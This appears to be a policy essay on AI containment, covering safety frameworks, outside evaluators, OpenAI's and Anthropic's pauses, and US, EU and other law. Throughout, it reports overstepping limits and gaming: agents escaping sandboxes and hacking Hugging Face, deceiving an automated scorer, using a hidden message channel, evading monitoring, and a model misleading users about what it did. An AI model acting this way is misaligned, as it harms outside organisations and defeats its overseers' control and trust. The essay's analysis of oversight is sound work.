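A developer already has all the access it needs to judge its own safety case. OpenAI's guidelines call for several senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, to review each case and for each of them to be able to veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would add the board and some technical staff. More vetoes help, but everyone who holds one works for a company that loses money when a run stops. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, where the system of governance encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, a habit that a company can fall into without anyone lying.

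Without records, staff interviews and permission to run its own tests, an outside auditor can only check that the developer's paperwork is consistent. Financial ties to the developer also make an audit less convincing, because outsiders can't easily tell whether the auditor gave an honest opinion despite them. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it and pays for the work directly, although the two companies already ran a joint business group. More than 100 researchers and practitioners had signed AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which opposes evaluators having other significant business with the companies they assess and rules out payment that depends on the findings.

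Anthropic also calls Accenture its first embedded evaluator, meaning an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access. Such access lets evaluators examine versions of a model from the middle of training, which may show signs of scheming that are no longer visible later. It can also expose gaps in the safeguards. In a three-week pilot in March 2026, a METR researcher tested Anthropic's monitoring and found a flaw that would have let agents avoid most of it. The flaw was hard to spot without knowledge of the company's systems.

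Evaluators inside a company still depend on its cooperation. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI for the pilot that produced the coverage estimate. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied them, and the company received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. The evaluators had not checked OpenAI's claim that it had fixed the flaws affecting its live safeguards.

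In November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on better terms, as Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to test claims, including that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert the company during internal use. OpenAI may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

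Employees also have to feel free to talk. OpenAI dismissed three people in autumn 2026 for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Even if OpenAI is right, such a dispute could discourage other staff from reporting problems.

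A government body can assess containment without the developer's money and, if the law allows, without its permission. Inspectors already work on site in banking, nuclear power and meat production. To judge a containment case, a government body would need the same access as an embedded evaluator, along with the power to demand missing evidence and refuse approval. CAISI's work with OpenAI was voluntary, so the company controlled access. Politics can compromise a government's independence, for instance if it wants its own companies to win a race, and inspectors may hope for jobs in the industry. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. Government testers can also have containment failures of their own, as the UK institute's July test showed.

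The best arrangement would probably combine embedded evaluators, who can see what is happening, with a government body that can act on what they find. Charnock and colleagues propose something close to this for serious problems that a company's own board fails to resolve.

### Can the evidence justify going ahead?

Tests can reveal that a sandbox is escapable, but no number of clean results can prove that it cannot fail. Some researchers therefore trust safety evidence more when it supports stopping than when it supports proceeding. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, warned in TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* in 2024 that relying on testing might mean betting on tests that did not yet exist. Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's guidelines a good list, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objects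 to the safety case format, arguing that it harms people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development. A go-ahead requires only evidence that the failure rate is below the stated limit, which a developer may be able to provide for a narrow activity. The four-week hacking test could plausibly qualify if its network had no physical connection to any other, because the developer would then be relying more on an inspection of cables than on predictions about the model. The same evidence would be of little use in judging whether to release the model onto the internet, or in judging its successor.

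The amount of proof needed also depends on how bad the worst outcome could be. The security researcher Sean Heelan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks developers should train agents only if they can guarantee that doing so won't interfere with other people's systems. Mowshowitz would accept some expected damage if the developer could and did pay for it, but not if the damage might be unbounded.

In December 2026, OpenAI's leaders suggested that companies prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. For the first limit, the proof would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI would set the limits partly by how well a model predicts text, but it calculated its published scores on its own private code, so outsiders cannot verify them. A developer that controls the measurement could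 pass a limit without anyone else knowing that a new proof was due.

Clymer and colleagues propose that any approval be temporary and that auditors withdraw it as soon as new evidence undermines the safety case. This makes it less risky to approve a system on imperfect evidence, provided that people can repair the first failure. If the first failure could be irreversible, the evidence has to be good enough before the run starts.

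## What have AI companies promised, and what have they done?

Whether a developer waits for good evidence before starting a run depends mostly on its own safety framework, a published policy on which safeguards each capability requires. METR developed the basic idea in early 2023. METR's policy director Chris Painter explained in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025) that each company has to ask which abilities it would be unprepared to handle if its models showed them today.

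### Thresholds and what they trigger

Suppose a company decides that it could not safely run a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. That ability becomes a capability threshold. A model that reaches it must reliably refuse to give this help, and the company's security must keep thieves from copying the weights and removing the refusals. Staff test each new model against the threshold. If a model reaches it before these safeguards are ready, the company stops advancing capabilities until they are.

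Painter thinks the main attraction of such a policy is that people who disagree about how soon dangerous AI will arrive can all accept it. Someone who thinks the danger is decades away gives up nothing, because the safeguards apply only once tests find a dangerous ability. Painter also noticed that managers take safety staff more seriously, including in hiring, when unfinished safety work could delay the next model. By early 2025, up to 20 companies had promised to publish such policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features that company policies share.

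A company tests whether a model has crossed a hacking threshold by letting it hack. Safeguards that depend on the result therefore come too late to protect outsiders from the test.

The results also leave room for judgement. Painter warned in 2025 that companies would find it harder to show that a model lacked a dangerous ability, because models were starting to pass even tests that had taken months to build. Anthropic ran into this problem in February 2026, when it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. In August, by contrast, OpenAI treated Astra, an unreleased model, as if it had reached the top hacking threshold because it could not rule that out.

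### Does any framework make training wait?

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risk from a model that reaches a "High" threshold before releasing it. At the next level, "Critical", the company must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. A group of senior staff recommends the safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

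Among the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, this comes closest to barring further training until containment is secure. But its effect depends on when OpenAI decides that a model is Critical. After the July breach, AI safety experts argued that the company's models had already reached that level, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. OpenAI first invoked the Critical threshold on 7 August, for Astra, which it says had no part in the breach.

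OpenAI's definitions give the experts some support. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026 written to meet legal requirements, describes two ways for a model to reach the top hacking tier. The first is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, and it is arguable whether the July agents did that. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal, which better fits what the agents did.

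That document covers released models and, only "in some cases", internal ones, where the worry is that a model might get around oversight.

Anthropic's commitments depend on its competitors. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from July, describes two situations in which the company will delay development if necessary. Both involve a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace Anthropic's research staff or that marks a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

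In the first situation, Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

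Both situations will be rare. Amodei says that American AI companies are seldom more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that it is ahead of all its competitors. Evidence about every competitor's safeguards is also hard to get, and Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

Outside those two situations, internal use doesn't have to wait either. If Anthropic finds that a model its staff are using poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway research than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days, though staff can keep using the model in the meantime.

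Google DeepMind's framework, as revised in September 2025, calls for a review of the safety case before release. It extends the review to large-scale internal use only for models that could greatly speed up AI research. It has no rule requiring proof of containment before training.

No company has bound itself to show that containment is secure before every increase in capability. OpenAI and Anthropic also aim much of their policy at disasters. OpenAI's legal framework covers harms such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in losses, and Anthropic's policy covers existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. AI agents could break into a company like Hugging Face without causing harm on either scale.

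### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic's first policy was stricter, with a promise to pause that did not depend on what anyone else did. In 2023 the company wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran its safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

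| Version | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Anthropic promises to pause training if its models outrun its safeguards |
| 2.0, October 2024 | The promise stays, but a model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided no longer triggers stricter safeguards automatically |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic commits to delay only in situations that depend on its competitors |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Anthropic makes clear that it may still pause when the policy doesn't require it |
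| 3.4, July 2026 | If overall progress is steady, the threshold for automated research is not crossed, even if AI tools have made that progress much faster than it would otherwise be |

Some of the smaller revisions look like ordinary learning. In the policy's first year, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It then lengthened the interval to six months, explaining that frequent deadlines led to rushed and less useful tests. That may well be true, but Anthropic also loosened its own limit after missing it.

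In 2024, Anthropic changed how it treats a model's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep running there. A model that can do this is about the hardest kind to stop. Anthropic decided that the ability, at the level it had originally set, didn't justify stricter protection. If a model reached that level, the company would now do more testing and prepare safeguards faster.

Anthropic gave up an unconditional promise in version 3.0, which Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the think tank GovAI describe as the policy's most significant update yet (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused, the least careful could be left to set the pace. It also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Yet Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the situation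 it describes "has not yet arisen", so it dropped the promise because of harm that keeping it might do in the future.

METR had foreseen the difficulty. Painter explains that its early proposals included an escape clause for a company that believed stopping would make the world more dangerous. The company could continue, but it had to tell the authorities that the overall risk was intolerable and press for government intervention.

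Anthropic's present policy keeps part of the earlier escape clause, which was meant for emergencies, but Anthropic no longer needs an emergency to continue. If it justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other developers already create, it must publish a comparison with them and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must also approve. In other cases, the chief executive and one designated officer decide.

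The July 2026 revision matters because crossing the research threshold makes a model "highly capable", which means the commitments to delay can apply. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers thought this was largely because AI was helping with the work, according to an Associated Press story on WPXI. METR's estimate doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because the policy uses a broader measure of progress and a different baseline. But the numbers are close enough that a change in the policy's wording could determine whether it has.

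### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's first stoppage came right after the Hugging Face breach, when it suspended frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work separately before allowing that work to resume. It also quarantined the weights of the research model that had done most of the damage.

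OpenAI published its announcement about Astra, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), on 7 August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had slowed work on the model, as its Preparedness Framework required, and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security rules.

Eleven days later OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. After the pause, its largest planned run and many smaller jobs that didn't yet meet the new rules stayed on hold. OpenAI gave safety and alignment research priority on the rebuilt systems.

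OpenAI had never before paused development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Its new safeguards came after outsiders had already been harmed. The company told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but agreed that the breach had made them more urgent.

Anthropic did not follow with a pause of its own. It said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That claim is open to doubt, because Anthropic's own models had broken into three organisations.

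OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. When an agent in training got online on 20 September, the company halted training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. The escape had done outsiders little harm, so this second pause was much closer to a precaution than the first.

During the pause, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after its predecessor came out. The newer model was more likely to mislead users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business. OpenAI hopes to train future models from the same base, so it kept most of the underlying work.

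### Unplugging the models

When training restarted, the models had no live internet access. OpenAI explained the policy in October. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the company had built an "offline world" of stored web pages so that agents could practise browsing without visiting real sites.

Members of the public had been suggesting for months that AI labs disconnect their models. In September, an OpenAI security engineer complained that nearly every post he wrote drew five to ten comments saying so, InfoCom reports. He replied that training depends on many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers are constantly building and changing the environments the models train in. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, thought that cutting data centres off from the internet would mean moving research teams into them,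 and doubted that this would be worth it for a company acting alone.

OpenAI now says that training and most tests don't need live access. This makes it harder to argue that its connections in July were unavoidable, although building the offline collection took a lot of work.

OpenAI's new system had security flaws even without internet access. When OpenAI had its own agents attack the system, they found ways out of the virtual computers meant to hold them and a hidden way to exchange messages. OpenAI fixed the flaws it found and extended its monitoring. It plans to keep the system offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it has not explained what safeguards would be sufficient. Anthropic began limiting its newest models' access to the open internet two weeks before OpenAI's announcement.

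An outside review in October found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents.

In November OpenAI set out rules for the whole life of a model. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. These rules go further than the 2025 framework because the reviews apply to every frontier model, whether or not it has reached the Critical threshold.

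OpenAI's new system for stopping a run is called Control Room. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, the software running a model requests permission from Control Room each time the model is about to produce output. Staff or an automated monitor can stop a job by withdrawing that permission. The halt can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores Control Room's last reply. If Control Room fails or is attacked, frontier research models stop until it recovers.

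That last feature is the most valuable because, with Control Room, the model should stop if the stopping system fails. In September, the agent kept running when the automatic stop failed.

OpenAI also requires an approved safety justification for any research job in which a model acts as an agent. In practice this is close to the containment-first view, because someone has to justify the job's safety before it runs. InfoCom reports that the company makes training conditional on being able to prevent unauthorised internet access at all times, but OpenAI's own staff decide whether that condition is met.

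### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if he was not satisfied with progress on safety. The company is also holding back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

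Amodei added a rule that he calls an experiment. For 14 days after training a new frontier model, Anthropic will not use it for research that makes later models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. The rule addresses the worry that models are speeding up the development of their successors, and it gives staff time to study a new model before they use it to develop more capable ones.

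The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the best case against taking Anthropic's claims at face value. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work, and many projects could plausibly be classified either way.

Anthropic had already mentioned the delay on 26 October, among the risks to investors in the documents for its stock market listing. The blog's author concedes that this is some evidence the delay is real, because a false statement in such a document carries legal risk.

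Progress at Anthropic will probably slow by less than six weeks. Its smaller experiments are continuing, and Amodei expects them to make up some, but not all, of the lost time. Competitors can keep training throughout.

Anthropic's six-week delay may improve containment even if the next model arrives only a few weeks later than planned. If Anthropic uses the time to fix real security holes, that model will start training in a more secure environment, which will benefit people outside the company.

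Anthropic may have lost more through an earlier decision. Amodei wrote in October that the company had withheld Mythos, then its most powerful model, between February and June, and had probably given up much of a several-month lead.

### What the safeguards cost

OpenAI says that meeting its new security rules brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The only burden it has quantified is monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output. A developer with 1,200 chips would therefore need about 200 of them for monitoring, and could run about a sixth fewer agents than it could without monitoring. The computing power needed varies a lot between kinds of work.

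The two announced pauses lasted about 25 days in total, or 7% of a year, and affected only some of the company's training. Monitoring uses resources every day, so over several years it could easily be a greater burden on a developer than occasional pauses, which gives managers a lasting incentive to cut it back.

The spending gives OpenAI more time to respond. In OpenAI's replay of the July attack, the new system raised its first alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

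Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company has also fixed more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses. In its listing documents, it warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

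Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. Funds that track a major stock index had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

### How much are the promises worth?

In 2026, OpenAI halted valuable work twice and dropped a finished model, which disproves the most cynical prediction, that no leading company would ever stop. Its written threshold also seems to have mattered. When staff could not rule out that Astra was Critical, the framework specified what they had to do next, and the company slowed down without waiting for Astra to hurt anyone.

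The companies also began to act earlier. OpenAI paused first after a serious break-in, and then after an escape that did little damage. Anthropic delayed its model even though no incident had occurred.

Still, the first pause came too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble in May and June, but the safety framework did not require them to stop, because it relied on capability thresholds and nobody had declared one crossed. A rule requiring a pause whenever an agent got out of its sandbox would have applied weeks before the attack. After September, OpenAI acted as though it had such a rule.

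More seriously, companies can withdraw their own promises. Anthropic's unconditional commitment lasted less than two and a half years. The policy that replaced it lets the company choose whether to be more careful than required, as it was in November. OpenAI's November rules are stricter than anything in its 2025 framework, but its leadership could relax them just as quickly if a competitor pulled ahead.

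Embedded evaluators could not make a company keep a rule that it has decided to drop, but they could help outsiders learn when that happened. They would check the claims that are now hardest to verify, such as the date a training run starts or how staff use a new model during its first 14 days. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei, who runs an AI company himself, as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

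## What does the law require before anyone is harmed?

As of December 2026, the laws in force on frontier AI mostly require developers to publish a safety plan and report certain incidents. A developer can't withdraw these requirements as it can its own safety policy, but no American law in force makes it show that its containment works before it trains a stronger model. European rules come closer, but mainly for companies that have signed a voluntary code. Members of Congress have proposed much stronger powers, but none of those proposals is law.

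### California, New York and Illinois

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers, before training a model, to have a way to shut it down completely. A year later he signed SB 53, a less strict successor that took effect on 1 January 2026. It is the first frontier AI safety law in the United States, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

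SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from their own use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state regular summaries of how they assess those risks.

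SB 53 covers internal use, but it lets the developer decide what its framework contains. If OpenAI had written in its framework that it would run hacking tests without monitors, doing so would not have violated the framework. California can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, but SB 53 gives no official the power to stop a training run or block a release.

Supporters see this restraint as an advantage. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the aim as gathering evidence for later regulation without freezing an important technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions to enforce the law. Both points depend on how much the state learns from developers, which makes the incident-reporting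 rules very important.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition of a reportable incident as California's law, so any gap in that definition affects all three.

### Did OpenAI have to report the July breach?

Booth reported that no law required OpenAI to disclose the breach of Hugging Face. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, concluded more cautiously that OpenAI arguably had no such duty, because the breach may not have been a "critical safety incident" under the state laws.

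The laws list four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to either more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The breach injured nobody, and its known costs were far below $1 billion.

The remaining category does not require an injury. It covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert" the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.

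The agents got past OpenAI's restrictions and used stolen information to complete its test, which looks like deception. Arnold and Llerena also offer a more innocent reading, that the agents were using every available means to solve their task. In July the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. It later came to light that they had tried to fool the automated scorer, which makes deception easier to argue.

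A lawyer for OpenAI could still contest this, because the deception must be a means of subverting controls or monitoring. The agents left the sandbox by exploiting software flaws, which defeated a control but did not obviously deceive anyone. They did try to deceive the scorer, but it only graded answers, and OpenAI had no monitor running on these tests. If a court accepted this reading, a developer could reduce the number of incidents it must report by monitoring its models less.

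The condition about evaluations is easier to meet. OpenAI could argue that a hacking test is designed to elicit hacking. Arnold and Llerena answer that this test was meant to measure hacking on set tasks in a controlled environment, and that OpenAI doesn't appear to have planned for an attack on a real company.

They think catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet. The breach caused limited financial loss, far short of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. It showed that agents could carry out an attack on their own, but most improvements in AI capability also make the possible consequences worse. A regulator could respond that the law requires evidence of increased risk, not an actual disaster. Unlike an ordinary improvement in test scores, the breach also showed that a developer had failed to contain a dangerous ability.

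Every condition must be met, so uncertainty about each one compounds. Suppose OpenAI's lawyers had thought a court was 70% likely to find deception aimed at controls, 80% likely to find that the test was not designed to elicit it, and 40% likely to find increased catastrophic risk. If those judgements were independent, the chance that the law required a report would be about 22% (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.4).

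Arnold and Llerena mainly object that the test is circular. Often nobody can tell whether a model deceived its developer, or how dangerous the episode was, without an investigation. A report is supposed to start that investigation, yet the duty to report depends on what the investigation finds. Even a mandatory report would contain little more than the date and a short summary. It would not have to explain how secure the sandbox was, what instructions the agents had, or whether staff had seen similar incidents before. Requiring that last detail would have revealed OpenAI's warnings from May and June.

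Arnold and Llerena would instead base reporting on whether the government or the public could learn something new about risk from an incident. Unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced hacking ability and security failures would all be good reasons to report, and the July breach involved all three. A developer busy stopping an attack could send a brief notice first and a full account later. They also want regular reports on unreleased models, with minimum standards for the risk assessments on which those reports are based. Without such standards, a company that must report its findings has a reason to assess less.

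Information that a company reports can also fail to reach the people who need it. Some state laws restrict what officials may share from companies' assessments of internal use, and Arnold and Llerena point out that a warning relevant to national security is of little use if it stays inside a state agency in Illinois.

### Is the catastrophe threshold too high?

The threshold figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion recur throughout American proposals. Such a threshold keeps small companies' ordinary software faults out of a law about disasters and is clearer than a phrase such as "serious harm". It also limits what officials can do to a company they dislike, which matters most if they can shut down its work.

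These advantages are weak for incident reports. A short report takes a company little effort, and the government would hear about an accident that killed 50 people even if the company didn't report it. The threshold also applies to each incident separately. If AI agents broke into 1,000 companies in separate incidents and each company lost $5 million, the total damage would be $5 billion, but no single break-in would come close to the threshold.

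Arnold and Llerena suggest a wide definition for basic reports and a narrow one for more onerous disclosures, so that the threshold rises with the burden. The same reasoning supports a high threshold for ordering a company to halt its work, but officials could not then use such an order against the risk of more break-ins like the one at Hugging Face.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has set duties for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, has this risk. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine developers and require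 them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

Most leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed the accompanying Code of Practice, a recognised way to show that they comply. Meta refused to sign. Signatories agree to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable, including the risks of cyberattacks and loss of control. This commitment is the closest current regulation comes to the containment-first view, because it can apply before release. But each company proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk and judges whether its models meet them, while the Commission's AI Office checks its reasoning.

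The Code also gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models, even if the breach has not caused a billion dollars in damage. It is weaker on research models, because the Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the European market. It is less clear how far those duties cover a model that is never released.

American officials might learn about American companies from these reports. Arnold and Llerena note that the Act lets the EU share confidential information with countries that sign an agreement to protect it.

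### Britain, Australia and China

Britain has no law specifically on frontier models. Its AI Security Institute tests them with the developers' agreement, but it can't demand access, require a developer to fix its containment or block a release.

Australia has no such law either, and in late 2025 its government dropped a plan for mandatory AI safeguards. Australian privacy law requires organisations to report serious breaches of the data they hold. An organisation that hasn't noticed a break-in can't report it, so the rule is of little help when only the AI developer knows. The Medicare breach has put tougher rules back on the government's agenda.

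Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Officials use these checks largely to control the content these services produce. The rules exempt research and internal use if no service is offered to the Chinese public, so they don't cover the stages at which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models escaped.

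### What Washington can already do

Federal policy relies mainly on voluntary cooperation. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before wider release. The order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

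The same month, the administration showed that it could stop a release anyway. It used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of June. This was a strong power, but it was not tied to any published safety test that Anthropic could try to pass.

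Trump's voluntary accord with six companies comes closer to a containment rule. The companies agreed to make sure their models don't hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways. Trump called this promise morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine. On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

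### Four proposals for stopping a developer

The main proposals before Congress would replace this arrangement with defined government powers. They differ over whether the government must approve a model in advance or may intervene only when it finds a danger.

| Proposal | When the government could act | Who would decide | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | A model poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary, with review by a court | In a House committee; one sponsor is revising it |
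| MONITOR Act | A developer wants to release an advanced model | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | A model fails government standards or seems unacceptably dangerous | Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft in the House |
| Anthropic's draft | A model poses an imminent risk of catastrophe from one of three causes | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Private draft |

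#### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the July breach. The bill copies much of California's definition of a critical safety incident, but makes loss of control reportable even if nobody is hurt. Under this bill, OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that the breach fell outside the definition, although the bill doesn't define "loss of control".

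Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding of danger. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Violations could cost $10 million a day.

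The Secretary could have used this power to keep OpenAI from restarting its hacking tests on 7 July, but in practice OpenAI would first have had to report what its staff had seen. The Secretary would then have had to find a present or impending risk of 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. At the time, even OpenAI's leaders hadn't grasped what the agents' message board meant.

The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need ongoing assessment by a licensed outside organisation. The assessors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A sufficiently useful model could pass that test and still be quite dangerous, and the people exposed to the danger might not be the ones who benefit.

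The bill's computing threshold of 10^26 operations is a further weakness, because a new official could raise it but not lower it. At the rate of progress Carlsmith cites, in a little over two years developers could match a model just above today's threshold with a tenth of the computing power. The law would then not cover a new model with the same abilities.

#### The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing system, in which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would carry out the checks. Requiring approval before release would protect the public better than an emergency power, but it would not by itself have prevented the July breach, which involved an unreleased model.

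The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government standards. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, could limit how fast a company's capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. The draft would also make developers liable for some harm to third parties.

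Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the congressional bills, and it is the closest to the containment-first view. A regulator could stop a developer from proceeding until its safeguards were good enough. But a check before internal use comes after much of the training, and evaluators may need to run dangerous tests. The government's standards would therefore also have to cover how developers contain systems during training and testing.

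Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it became law, but the Commerce Secretary's power to order an emergency halt would begin almost immediately.

#### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has privately offered lawmakers a bill that would let a judge in Washington, D.C. halt a model's release or use if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could ask the judge to act, and the bill would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Outside evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would have 72 hours to report such a risk.

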